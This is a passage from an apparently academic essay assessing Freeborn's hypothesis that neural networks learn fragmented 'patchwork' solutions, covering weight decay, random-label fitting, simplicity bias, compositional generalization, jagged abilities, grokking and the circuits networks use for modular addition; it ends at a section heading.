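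*Stability* is the claim that training then leaves a patchwork solution in place. Once the patchwork gives the right answer for every training example, a unified solution would score no better, so the loss creates almost no pressure to replace the patchwork.

Freeborn therefore argues that unification usually needs some added pressure toward simplicity. It also needs a domain with a simple rule that the network can represent. He suggests more tentatively that how the inputs are encoded also matters, because the encoding can preserve or obscure the rule.

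*Weight decay*, a common addition to training, shows what added pressure means. Instead of minimizing the loss L(θ) alone, where θ stands for all the parameters, training minimizes

L(θ) + λ‖θ‖²

The second term is the sum of the squared parameters multiplied by a small constant λ. When the network fits its training data, the slope of L is close to zero, but the slope of the second term is 2λθ, which keeps pulling every parameter toward zero. Training can therefore keep changing the network after it gets the training answers right. In Freeborn's modular-addition experiment, which used weight decay, the network first memorized its training sums and much later began to answer unfamiliar ones correctly, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

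The stability claim needs a small qualification. The usual loss for a classifier is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. The loss is zero only when p = 1, which the network can approach but never reach. So even without weight decay, training keeps pushing the parameters, though more and more weakly.

Stability does not favor patchworks over unified solutions. The loss creates no pressure to change either kind of solution once it fits the data, so if training reached a unified solution first, it would stay there too. The argument therefore depends mostly on discoverability.

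### Fitting random labels

The best-known evidence for availability comes from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016). Chollet's shuffled digits, described earlier, are a small version of the same experiment. Zhang and colleagues trained a network called Inception, with about 1.65 million parameters, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten categories. Without weight decay or similar aids, the network correctly labeled all the training photographs and about 86% of the held-out ones.

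The researchers then gave every training photograph a random label and trained the network again with the same settings. It still reached 100% on the training set, but got 9.8% on held-out photographs, about what guessing would achieve with ten categories. Training took longer by only a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images of random noise. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, a bigger version of Inception learned 95.2% of about a million random labels.

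In a variation of the experiment that comes closer to fractured understanding, Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels. The network still fitted the whole training set, but its held-out accuracy fell gradually as the share of random labels grew. It had learned the pattern in the correct labels and memorized the incorrect ones.

They also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels for n training examples of d numbers each. As with the squaring function, the network fits its targets using bends. It uses d parameters to place the examples at different points along a line, n to put a bend just before each example, and another n to set how much the slope changes at each bend. From left to right, each bend can correct the output for the next example without changing the outputs for earlier ones. The result is an extreme patchwork, with a separate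 bend for every example. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so 103,072 parameters would be enough, about a sixteenth of the number in Inception.

The evidence for availability isn't out of date, because today's networks are far larger than these and have more room to memorize. But it shows only what a network can do when there is nothing else to learn, not that networks handle real labels the same way. Even memorization may be less piecemeal than it looks. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that the parameters of a network trained on random labels align with the main directions in which the images vary. This alignment can sometimes help the network learn a new task faster, so the network must have learned something about the images in general.

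### Whether training already prefers simple functions

Discoverability is harder to defend, because there is considerable evidence that training favors simple functions without being told to.

One piece of evidence is *double descent*. Statisticians traditionally expected that as a model became more flexible, its test error would fall, then rise as it began to fit noise. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) reviews experiments by Mikhail Belkin and others in which the error did rise until the model was just flexible enough to fit every training example, but fell again beyond that point, sometimes below its previous minimum. Larger models can represent more patchworks, yet they did better on new cases. A common explanation is that a larger set of functions also contains smoother ones that fit the data, and that training tends to pick them.

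Freeborn discusses double descent and suggests that standard training methods may be biased toward simpler, more stable solutions. This is in tension with his claim that pressure toward simplicity has to be added. If ordinary training already has this bias, it may produce less fragmented understanding than he thinks.

The bias is easy to see in a linear model. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has the inputs (1, 2) and the answer 5. Infinitely many weights fit this example, including (5, 0) and (1, 2). If both weights start at zero, gradient descent can only move them in the direction of the training input, so it ends at (1, 2). This solution has the smallest sum of squares, 5 compared with 25 for (5, 0), even though the training included no penalty on large weights. Zhang and colleagues show that the same happens in linear models generally.

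Deep networks, though nonlinear, show signs of a similar bias toward simple functions. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) summarizes research in which a simple linear classifier could account for most of a network's early progress, and more complicated functions appeared later in training. Other researchers have found that the functions networks are most likely to learn tend to have short descriptions.

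But preferring simple functions doesn't necessarily lead to correct ones. In the linear example, if the true rule is y = 5x₁, the learned weights (1, 2) give 1 instead of 5 for the inputs (1, 0). The simplest solution for the same data also depends on the units. Recording the second input in units half as large changes the training inputs to (1, 4), and the same procedure then gives about 0.29 for (1, 0).

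Sterkenburg and colleagues think this is a general problem for explanations of deep learning that appeal to simplicity. Classical learning theory includes proofs that a sufficiently restricted *class* of models will perform about as well on new data as on training data. The newer explanations concern the simplicity of individual models, which depends on the language used to describe them, and the philosophers know of no comparable theorem for that. In their view, saying that networks generalize because they tend to learn simple functions doesn't explain why those functions should be the right ones. The reason may be that the world is simple, or that people collect and organize data in ways that leave simple patterns in it.

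Simplicity bias counts against a patchwork of hundreds of unrelated pieces, which takes a long description, but it can favor another kind of fracture, the shortcut. "Grass means dog" is simpler than any rule about the shapes of animals, and training may find it first for that reason. Freeborn uses shortcuts as evidence for discoverability. They are good evidence that training can stop at a rule that is only locally reliable, but not that it prefers many separate pieces to one rule.

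*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to predict when a network will stop relying on a shortcut. It treats learning as compression, using the description-length formula L(H) + L(D | H) from the previous section. In the earlier example, the grass rule was wrong about 2% of photographs, and listing its exceptions took about 0.14 bits per photograph. Suppose a rule about shape makes no mistakes but takes 10,000 more bits to describe. With 1,000 photographs, the grass rule gives the shorter total description, but above about 70,000, the shape rule does. On a partly synthetic test, Marty and colleagues found that networks moved from simple shortcuts to more complex features in the same order as an ideal compressor would.

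This weakens the stability claim, because more data can push a network toward a better rule without any change to the loss. However, the additional photographs have to include exceptions to the grass rule. If every dog is on grass and no cat is, that rule classifies every photograph correctly, no matter how many are added.

*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) supports Freeborn's view that weight decay pushes networks toward simple rules. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a given result, and the paper argues that minimizing the size of a network's weights strongly favors functions with short programs. But weight decay made little difference in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. With randomly cropped training images, Inception got 89.05% of held-out photographs right with weight decay and 89.31% without it. Freeborn could fairly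 reply that these photographs came from the same source as the training data, so the scores wouldn't show whether the network had become more unified. But then good performance on ordinary test data neither supports nor undermines his account of what unification requires.

### Whether scale is enough

Freeborn concludes from the conditionality thesis that if patchworks require few resources, adding parameters will not by itself overcome fragmentation, because the larger network can still be a patchwork.

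*Compositional generalization*, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts, should be possible for a system with a reusable rule but not for one with a separate answer for each combination. Testing for it gives only indirect evidence of which kind of system a model is, since researchers measure the model's answers and usually don't check what structure produced them.

The early results mostly support Freeborn. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) describes SCAN, a test on which standard networks did badly when instructions combining "jump" with other words were withheld from training. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) reports that when Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned language models to turn sentences into formal expressions, larger models handled new combinations no better than smaller ones, and sometimes worse. Larger models did do better when they learned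 from examples in the prompt instead, but they still did worse than smaller fine-tuned models.

More recent results on scale are more favorable. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) found that standard networks learned to generalize to new combinations as data and model size increased. This held across different ways of encoding the task, as long as the training examples covered enough of the possible tasks.

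The condition about coverage is important. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) varied the amount and the diversity of data separately, and found that generalization depended on diversity rather than amount. Image networks that saw enough different combinations of concepts came to represent each concept as a separate component that could be added to others, so they represented a red cube roughly as a "red" part plus a "cube" part. The researchers proved that a network with this structure can generalize perfectly after seeing only a few combinations. Two widely used pretrained image models, DINO and CLIP, did better than chance on the paper's tests but were far from perfect, which suggests that they have this structure only in part.

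Language models allow a more direct measurement. Answering a question such as "When was the author of *The Hobbit* born?" takes two steps, or *hops*: finding the author, then his date of birth. The *compositionality gap* is the share of questions that a model gets wrong even though it can answer each step separately. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) measured this gap on four tasks.

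| Comparison | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters | 72% to 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters | 74% to 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model | 41% to 31% |
| GPT-4o to o4-mini, a reasoning model | 49% to 18% |

Size clearly helped, but the gap did not shrink between the Llama models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. The change from GPT-4o to o4-mini made a larger difference than that increase in size, probably because a reasoning model can write down the answer to the first step and then treat the second as an ordinary question. These models are all from 2024 and 2025, so the figures don't show how large the gap is in the strongest models of 2026, most of which also reason before answering.

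The remaining difficulty seems to lie in the second hop. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reviews several studies of this in models that answer without writing down intermediate steps. In one, a model could use a fact as the first step of a new question even if it had never combined that fact with others in training, but it could use a fact as the second step only if it had already seen the fact in that position. A model might therefore have stored Tolkien's birth date and still be unable to use it when it first had to work out that the question was about Tolkien. This is close to what Freeborn means by fracture, since the model has the knowledge but can reach it only by some routes. Architecture can help. A transformer that applies the same parameters at several successive stages has combined facts it had not combined before, presumably because whatever it stores is available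 at every stage.

Training methods matter as well. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) trained small models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and receives a reward for correct ones. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained only on puzzles with three or four numbers, solved nearly 70% of those with five and about 40% of those with six when it had 32 attempts at each. The models also learned to solve puzzles that required patterns of calculation, such as A/B + C, that the researchers had removed from training.

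Taken literally, Freeborn's claim about parameters holds up fairly well. But developers rarely add parameters without also adding data, and when the data are diverse enough, scaling up does seem to bring some of the unification that he thinks scale can't bring by itself. The conditionality thesis can accommodate this if we count diverse data as a form of pressure, since separate answers become harder to store as the number of combinations grows. The thesis would then be less distinctive, though, because it would no longer give much reason to doubt the usual method of building larger models.

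### The dispute over unification

The conditionality thesis is also meant to clarify Prasetya's disagreement with Erasmus and Brunet about whether neural networks can have unifying explanations. According to Freeborn, the dispute began in 2021, when Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argued that four standard philosophical accounts of explanation apply to neural networks, however complex the networks are. These include explaining an event by deriving it from laws and explaining it by describing the mechanism that caused it.

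Prasetya was replying to this when he objected that every network needs its own derivation. He pointed out that they had left out a fifth account, Kitcher's, on which complexity does matter. Erasmus and Brunet answered that a less unifying explanation still explains something.

Under the conditionality thesis, Freeborn expects networks to have unified structure where there is sustained pressure toward compression and the domain has a simple rule, and a patchwork elsewhere. This prediction is about how a network models its task, but that also affects how we can explain the network. If a network has one procedure for adding any pair of numbers, we can explain all of its answers by describing that procedure, without going through its parameters one by one.

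This doesn't fully answer Prasetya. A procedure that explains every answer one network gives may not explain the answers of another network trained on the same task. Kitcher's standard would favor an explanation that covered both, so we would also need to know how often different networks arrive at the same procedure. The conditionality thesis doesn't predict how often that happens.

### Fracture and jaggedness

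Freeborn hopes the hypothesis will help explain why AI systems are good at some difficult tasks and bad at others that people find easy. He takes the name for this pattern, the "jagged frontier", from a 2023 working paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues at Harvard Business School.

In *Jagged Intelligence*, a 2026 essay in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that the pattern has persisted as AI systems have improved. She points out that they have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but sometimes fail at elementary problems. People who are good at one thing are often good at similar things, and Mitchell thinks this is much less true of AI.

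Her examples include both unevenness *across* tasks, such as doing well at advanced mathematics and badly at something simpler, and fracture *within* a task. To illustrate the second, she describes a word problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, and the size of the kiwis is irrelevant. Researchers at Apple reported in 2025 that all the models they tested did substantially worse when problems included irrelevant details like this. The models' ability to do the same task therefore depended on how the problem was worded.

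A system can perform unevenly across tasks without having a fractured understanding. It could have a unified model of each of ten subjects and know nothing about an eleventh, just as a pocket calculator can multiply large numbers but can't recognize a cat. Fragmentation also doesn't have to cause errors. A complete table of sums modulo 113 is as fragmented as possible, because it stores each sum separately, but it contains no errors.

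Unevenness can also have other causes. For example, GPT-6 Astra's much lower scores on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness could easily be due to lost memories rather than to a fractured understanding of the games.

We also judge unevenness by a human sense of difficulty, calling a system jagged when the tasks that are hard for it are not the ones that are hard for us. Freeborn acknowledges in a footnote that networks differ so much from people in architecture and training that we should expect their abilities to differ greatly too. He claims only that fracture "may be one cause" of the jagged pattern.

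Whether fractured understanding is a real explanation depends on how much we know about the pieces. If someone sees a model do well on some problems and badly on similar ones, and concludes that its understanding must be fractured, they have only renamed the observation. But in another of Mitchell's examples, we know more. A network that classified photographs of skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture, because doctors had often included rulers when photographing malignant lesions. Knowing this, we can predict that the network will tend to overrate the danger of harmless lesions photographed with a ruler and underrate the danger of malignant ones photographed without one. The explanation is informative because those predictions could turn out to be wrong.

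The compositionality gap is somewhere in between. The numbers show only that models often fail to combine facts they know. The research on second hops also identifies which facts a model will be unable to combine, and traces this to how the model encountered them in training.

### People as patchworks

One objection is that people's understanding is also fragmented. Most of us can catch a ball without being able to say how, and a student may apply a formula correctly in a physics exam but forget it when she rides a bicycle. It therefore seems unfair to treat fragmented understanding as a defect of neural networks.

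Freeborn largely accepts this. He writes that much of human understanding, perhaps most of it, is tacit and probably piecemeal, such as walking, finding one's way, playing chess and learning a language. Chess grandmasters rely more on recognizing patterns than on calculating moves. He points out that a physicist who is good at catching balls would probably miss them on the moon, because her skill was adapted to the earth's gravity. Newton's laws would still work there, though they too fail near the speed of light. He regards all these skills as real understanding that falls short of the scientific ideal, and sees what networks learn in much the same way.

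This concession makes the hypothesis more plausible but less striking. The hypothesis now contrasts both machines and people with the best scientific theories, rather than machines with people. Many people developed those theories over a long time, and few individuals hold them in their heads.

People may still differ from AI systems in that they can often supplement their tacit skills with explicit rules. The physicist who missed the ball on the moon could work out where the next one would land. But this difference isn't sharp either. Some AI systems can write and run a program when they need an exact calculation, and Freeborn sees no reason in principle why artificial systems couldn't combine the two kinds of understanding as people do.

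The concession also makes it harder to explain jaggedness by fracture. If people and networks are both patchworks, being a patchwork can't be what makes networks seem so much more uneven. Networks might have more pieces, or smaller ones, but nobody has counted them. The pieces might also be in different places. People have similar bodies and schooling, so their abilities tend to break down at similar points, and teachers know from experience where those points are. A teacher isn't surprised when a child who can add small numbers makes mistakes with carrying, but she has no comparable experience of a network that can answer two questions separately and not together.

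## One rule or many heuristics: how networks do arithmetic

When a network gets a sum wrong, it may not have learned a general rule at all, whereas a child who makes mistakes with carrying has usually learned one and is applying it badly. Arithmetic is one of the few subjects in which researchers have checked for such a rule by examining the inner workings of trained networks, and they have found networks with one and networks without. Small networks trained only on modular addition can learn one procedure that covers every pair of numbers. Language models, for which sums are a small part of a vast amount of training text, seem to rely on a *bag of heuristics*, a collection of narrow rules whose combined effects produce the answer.

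### Late generalization

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on some of the entries in a table to fill in the rest. Each table gives the results of combining two numbers by an operation such as addition modulo 97. Every number is represented by an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 8 comes after 7.

In the best-known run from "Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets", a network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, held out for testing, it improved very little for the first 100,000 steps, but after about a million it got nearly all of those right too. The paper calls this late, rapid rise in test accuracy *grokking*.

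In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what a network learned when trained on addition modulo 113. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes through the training data. In his own version, Freeborn trained a two-layer transformer on 60% of the pairs, and it also grokked.

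Power and colleagues' networks did not reach this point on every table. They only memorized their training examples for x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even when those examples made up 95% of the table. Yet this rule is also short, taking 17 characters in Python, while a table of the answers takes more than 60,000 bits. A short rule is therefore not enough for unification, because training also has to be able to find it.

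### Adding by turning

The procedure that Nanda and colleagues found represents numbers as angles. Adding hours on a clock face, which is addition modulo 12, illustrates the idea. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 5 is at 150. Together they make 450 degrees, a full turn plus 90, which is 3 o'clock. Taking the remainder needs no separate step, because a full turn brings the hand back to where it started.

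The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which together fix a point on a circle. It then proceeds roughly as follows:

1. The first layer converts a and b into the cosines and sines of their angles, here called A and B.
2. The middle layers combine them according to two identities from trigonometry:

   cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

   sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

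3. The last layer gives every possible answer c, with angle C, the score cos(A + B − C). The score is highest when C is the same angle as A + B.

For 10 and 5, the cosines are 0.5 and −0.866, and the sines are −0.866 and 0.5. The identities give a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1, which is the position of 3.

One circle gives the right answer only a small advantage over its neighbors. On the clock, when the right answer is 3, it scores 1, but 2 and 4 still score 0.87. With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbors of the right answer score more than 0.998. The network therefore uses several circles at once, each of which spaces the same numbers by a different step. A second clock with steps of 150 degrees puts 2 and 4 far from 3. It puts 8 and 10 close to 3 instead, but the first clock gives those numbers low scores.

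| Answer to 10 + 5 | Score with 30° steps | Score with 150° steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 or 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 or 11 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 8 or 10 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The network that Nanda and colleagues examined most closely used five circles. On each, the number a is at an angle of 360° × ka/113, where the *frequency* k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. The score for an answer is roughly the sum of five cosines:

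score(c) = Σ_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6. The same formula applies to every pair, so this is a unified solution in Freeborn's sense.

### Telling the rule from a memorized table

Freeborn's evidence that his own network learned a rule comes from Fourier analysis, which rewrites a set of numbers as a sum of waves. For each possible answer, the network assigns a score to every pair (a, b). These scores fill a 113 by 113 grid, which can be written as a sum of 12,769 waves, each with one frequency in the a direction and one in the b direction. If the scores depend only on a + b, only the 113 waves with the same frequency in both directions remain. Scores memorized pair by pair need not fit this pattern, so they should spread over the whole set of waves, but Freeborn found that his network's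 scores were strongly concentrated.

A complete lookup table would also pass this test, because the correct answers depend only on a + b, however the system stores them. The concentration does rule out a table that covers only the training pairs, but accuracy on the held-out pairs had already ruled that out.

Nanda and colleagues have better evidence, because they also looked for waves in the network's weights. A table that scores the right answer 1 and every other answer 0 uses all 56 distinct frequencies, apart from the constant, equally. In the trained network, only six were prominent in the weights that encode the input numbers, and the later layers made significant use of five.

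They then tested the explanation by altering the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output scores made the loss much worse, while removing everything except those five reduced it by 70%. Replacing 433 of the 512 hidden units with the formula each one seemed to follow raised the loss by 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. The other 79 units did not fit a single-frequency formula as well, so the explanation is not quite complete, but few explanations of what a network does have passed such direct tests.

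Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and see a patchwork where there is a rule. Earlier work had found that networks trained on modular *multiplication* used waves of all frequencies, which suggested a messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the waves looked this way because researchers had used a Fourier transform suited to addition. Multiplying numbers amounts to adding exponents if we write each nonzero number as a power of the same base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 is 3⁶, which equals 1. A Fourier transform over the exponents showed only a few clear frequencies. This is closer to what Freeborn calls symbolic misalignment than to fracture, because the network had a simple rule in variables that nobody had tried.

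### A rule that grows before it shows

Nanda and colleagues showed that the network does not switch from a table to a rule at the moment test accuracy suddenly rises. They went back over the training run and measured how well the network would do on all pairs if it kept only the five frequencies it would eventually use, and how well it would do on its training pairs without those frequencies.

For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorized the training pairs and barely used the five frequencies. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, its answers on those pairs depended increasingly on the frequencies, but its test performance stayed poor. The memorized part then faded between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, and test accuracy jumped only during that stage.

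So for thousands of passes, the network contained much of a working rule, but other mechanisms outweighed it on new pairs. The syllogism circuit described earlier was in a similar position. A low test score shows that no general procedure determines a network's answers, but the network may still contain one. Researchers have to know which frequencies the finished network uses before they can look for them earlier in training, so this method explains grokking in hindsight but does not predict it.

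### Whether weight decay forces the change

Freeborn uses modular addition to support his view that unification needs added pressure, in this case weight decay. He writes, citing Power and colleagues, that the network would keep memorizing indefinitely without weight decay.

Most of the experiments in their paper used weight decay. According to an appendix, however, the researchers turned it off for the runs that illustrate grokking, to emphasize how late generalization can begin. The network that took a million steps to learn division had no weight decay.

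Weight decay makes a large difference. When Power and colleagues compared training methods on another table, it more than halved the amount of data needed, compared with most of the alternatives. Nanda and colleagues' networks took much longer to grok with less weight decay, and did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularization. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) propose an explanation based on the overall size of the weights. A network can fit its training data with weights of almost any size above some minimum, but it does well on test data only within a narrower range. If its weights start too large, it fits the training data early, and weight decay then slowly shrinks the weights into the range where it generalizes.

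In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, Kim (2026) develops a theory for linear models in which the delay before generalization is inversely proportional to the strength of weight decay when that strength is small, so halving it doubles the delay. Kim reports that the delay in modular addition follows the predicted scaling. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that weight decay also acts as a threshold that determines whether the wave structure forms. But Kim's formula can't be the whole explanation, because it predicts an infinite delay without weight decay, and Power and colleagues' network generalized without it.

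Several things other than weight decay could produce the change. Other penalties can replace it. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) tested two on modular addition and found that they affected the delay in much the same way. With one, which penalizes the sum of the parameters' absolute values, the sum of their squares rose while the network generalized, so shrinking the squares is not essential. Andrey Gromov's *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) also shows weights that begin to grow as grokking starts, and treats regularization as a way of speeding it up. Thilak and colleagues propose that brief instabilities in training, which they call slingshots, can cause grokking without any explicit penalty. Freeborn says that two spikes in his training curves are consistent with slingshots, so weight decay may not have been the only pressure in his experiment.

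Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, studied a model simple enough to show when weight decay is unnecessary. Their classifier has one input that always matches the label but is very faint, and many others that are pure noise. One set of experiments used 360 noise inputs and 400 training examples. Some of the noise correlates with the labels by chance, and the classifier fits those chance correlations quickly but learns the faint signal slowly. It grokked without weight decay. When the signal was very faint, strong enough weight decay prevented the classifier from reaching 95% test accuracy, because increasing the weight on the faint input raised the penalty by more than it reduced the classification loss.

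With fewer noise inputs than examples, the classifier cannot fit every label exactly from noise alone, so training keeps moving it toward the real signal. If there are more noise inputs than examples, it can fit every label by memorizing the noise, and in Gning and Dohmatob's analysis it then does no better than chance on new cases. This result is a small-scale version of Freeborn's stability claim, but it also shows that the claim depends on memorization leaving no error to correct.

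Modular addition seems to fall between these cases. The transformers have enough parameters to memorize every training answer, but their loss never quite reaches zero. The remaining pressure is weak, which may be why Power and colleagues' network took so long to generalize. Freeborn's thesis holds if "pressure" includes whatever remains in the loss and the training procedure, but his statement that the network would otherwise memorize indefinitely does not.

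The time a network takes to generalize also depends on how much data it trains on. Power and colleagues found that, near the smallest training sets that worked, removing another 1% of the data increased the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%. Nanda and colleagues found that, with enough data, performance on the training and test pairs improved together, with no delay. Such a network doesn't go through a long stage of memorization, so training doesn't always produce the patchwork first.

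### Clocks and pizzas

Prasetya argued that if different networks learned unrelated procedures for the same task, each network would need its own explanation. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues reported that this happened even in modular addition. They called the method that adds angles the "clock". Another method, which they called the "pizza", appeared when they changed how the transformer's attention worked. Some networks seemed to use both.

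A pizza network takes the midpoint between two numbers' positions on the circle instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, 10 is at 300 degrees and 5 is at 150, so their midpoint lies in the direction of 225 degrees. The midpoint of 1 and 2 lies in the opposite direction, at 45 degrees. Doubling either angle gives 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock, which is the sum of both pairs. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the center, so the network can find the sum by identifying the line.

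Unlike the clock, this method gives a weak signal when two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is close to the center whatever their sum. For example, the midpoint of 9 and 3 is the center, and so is the midpoint of 10 and 4, although the sums are different. Using several circles helps, because with 113 numbers a pair that is almost opposite on one circle may not be on another.

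Two papers from an overlapping group of researchers have since argued that the difference is less fundamental than it seemed. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined Zhong and colleagues' trained models and found that the supposed clock network had the same flat disc of midpoints in its first hidden layer as the pizza network. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. If they are right, adding angles correctly describes what the trained network achieves, but not how its first hidden layer does it.

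*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes a common template for how networks do modular addition. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which says that a number's remainders after division by certain smaller numbers can identify it. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The networks narrow down the answer with arcs of circles instead of exact remainders. A hidden unit becomes active when the answer lies in a certain arc of one circle, and the right answer is where the arcs from different circles overlap.

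McCracken and colleagues tested this on transformers and on plain layered networks, with one to four layers and many different moduli. In the plain networks, they could replace every hidden unit with a simple wave formula and still get every test answer right. The later layers of the transformers needed more complicated waves. Most networks used a handful of circles, a number that grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. But plain networks with one hidden layer and no trained encoding of the numbers used every available frequency, and the researchers don't know why.

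How well this answers Prasetya depends on what counts as the same procedure. The networks use different frequencies and often combine them differently, but a researcher can use one template to predict the general form of each hidden unit before inspecting it. This is a fairly unifying explanation of many networks, but it covers only one exceptionally regular task, and researchers disagreed for years about how to describe it.

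### Heuristics in language models

Freeborn contrasts these networks with the language models that Nikankin and colleagues studied in *Arithmetic without algorithms* (2025). Freeborn reports their finding that the models relied on many separate components rather than memorizing the sums or learning the rules of arithmetic. Some of these components are neurons that become active when one of the numbers falls within a certain range. Each such neuron can only make some answers more likely than others, so a correct answer depends on the combined effect of many.

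He argues that the conditions for unification were missing. A language model is trained to predict text, arithmetic is only a small part of that text, and there is no pressure toward compression specific to arithmetic. Developers commonly use weight decay for language models too, so the presence or absence of that penalty can't alone explain why the two kinds of network differ. A more plausible explanation is that the penalty applies to the whole model, and a simpler method of addition would reduce the total penalty only slightly.

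Freeborn also blames how language models receive numbers. They often split a long number into several *tokens*, the units of text that a model processes, and he argues that this breaks up its numerical structure. But he notes in a footnote to his other paper that Nikankin and colleagues mostly studied numbers small enough to be single tokens, so splitting can't directly explain the heuristics they found. It could still matter indirectly if learning to handle split numbers shaped how the models handle whole ones. However, the modular-addition networks also receive each number as one token and reach a very different result.

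### When votes add up to an algorithm

The contrast between a rule and a bag of heuristics is less clear at the level of individual units. In McCracken and colleagues' account, a hidden unit in a modular-addition network becomes active when the answer lies in a certain arc, and the network adds up the outputs of hundreds of such units to produce the answer. Each unit therefore follows a narrow rule, much as a single heuristic does.

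Narrow rules can even give exact answers to ordinary sums. Suppose one mechanism estimates that 47 + 38 is between 80 and 89, and another gives 5 as the last digit because the numbers end in 7 and 8. Neither is enough alone, but only 85 satisfies both. If the two mechanisms work for every pair of two-digit numbers, together they should count as an algorithm.

A better way to distinguish one rule from many heuristics is to check whether the pieces have a common source. In the modular-addition network, one formula describes most of the units, which differ mainly in which circle they use and where their arc begins. Once a researcher knows the formula, evidence that some units follow it makes it more likely that the rest do. This meets Votsis's test for a unified theory, which is that its parts support each other. A bag of heuristics fails the test if knowing that a neuron responds to numbers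 from 20 to 30 doesn't help predict how the model handles numbers from 60 to 70.

Unification is therefore a matter of degree, which people tend to miss when they call a model's method an "algorithm". A model might have a general method for finding the last digit and a set of unconnected rules for estimating size. Finding neurons with narrow ranges would not be enough to classify the model, since a general method might also use such neurons. A researcher would need to show that no short description generates them. As with modular multiplication, a researcher who fails to find one may only be looking at the wrong variables.

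### What happens with longer numbers

A network can use one unified procedure across its whole domain and still be unable to go beyond it. The modular-addition network has one symbol for each number from 0 to 112 and no way to represent 113. We therefore can't test it on longer numbers to see whether its procedure extends to them, as a rule should and a patchwork of heuristics should not.

For ordinary addition, the two readings predict different patterns of error as the numbers get longer. A system that carries correctly but slips in 1% of columns, independently, would get about 90% of ten-digit sums right, 61% of fifty-digit sums and 37% of hundred-digit sums. Accuracy can therefore fall with length even if the system has the rule. Heuristics tied to particular ranges should instead fail abruptly where the ranges end, even if the numbers are only slightly longer than before.

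Other heuristics would fail gradually, so the location of the errors is more informative than their number. Suppose a system decides whether to carry into a column by looking only at the two digits in the column to its right. This works unless those digits add up to 9 and their column also receives a carry. In random long sums that happens in about one column in twenty, so the system would get roughly 60% of ten-digit sums right. A system that applied the correct rule but made random slips could easily have the same score, but its errors could appear anywhere. The shortcut always fails on sums like 4,445 + 5,556, where it gives 9,901 instead of 10,001 because the carry from the last column has to pass through all the others.

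Freeborn says that language models are increasingly likely to fail at arithmetic as the numbers get larger, but the study he cites for this is from 2019, before the models he is discussing existed, so it can't establish how well the models of 2026 do. A score on long sums would also be hard to interpret if the model could use a calculator or write out its working. A model that writes down each column and its carry only has to add single digits internally, and a small table is enough for that. It could then add very long numbers correctly with the same bag of heuristics inside, because the unifying rule would be in the text it writes.

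## Whether boundaries inside a network cause sharp failures

Local fracturing, one of the five faults in Freeborn's hypothesis, depends on the idea that a very small change to an input can move it across a region boundary and abruptly change the answer.

Crossing a region boundary in a ReLU network can't make the output jump, because the network's linear pieces join continuously and only the slope changes at the boundary. If K is the steepest slope anywhere in the network, moving the input by a small distance d can move the output by at most Kd, however many boundaries lie in between.

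### How a continuous function can change its answer

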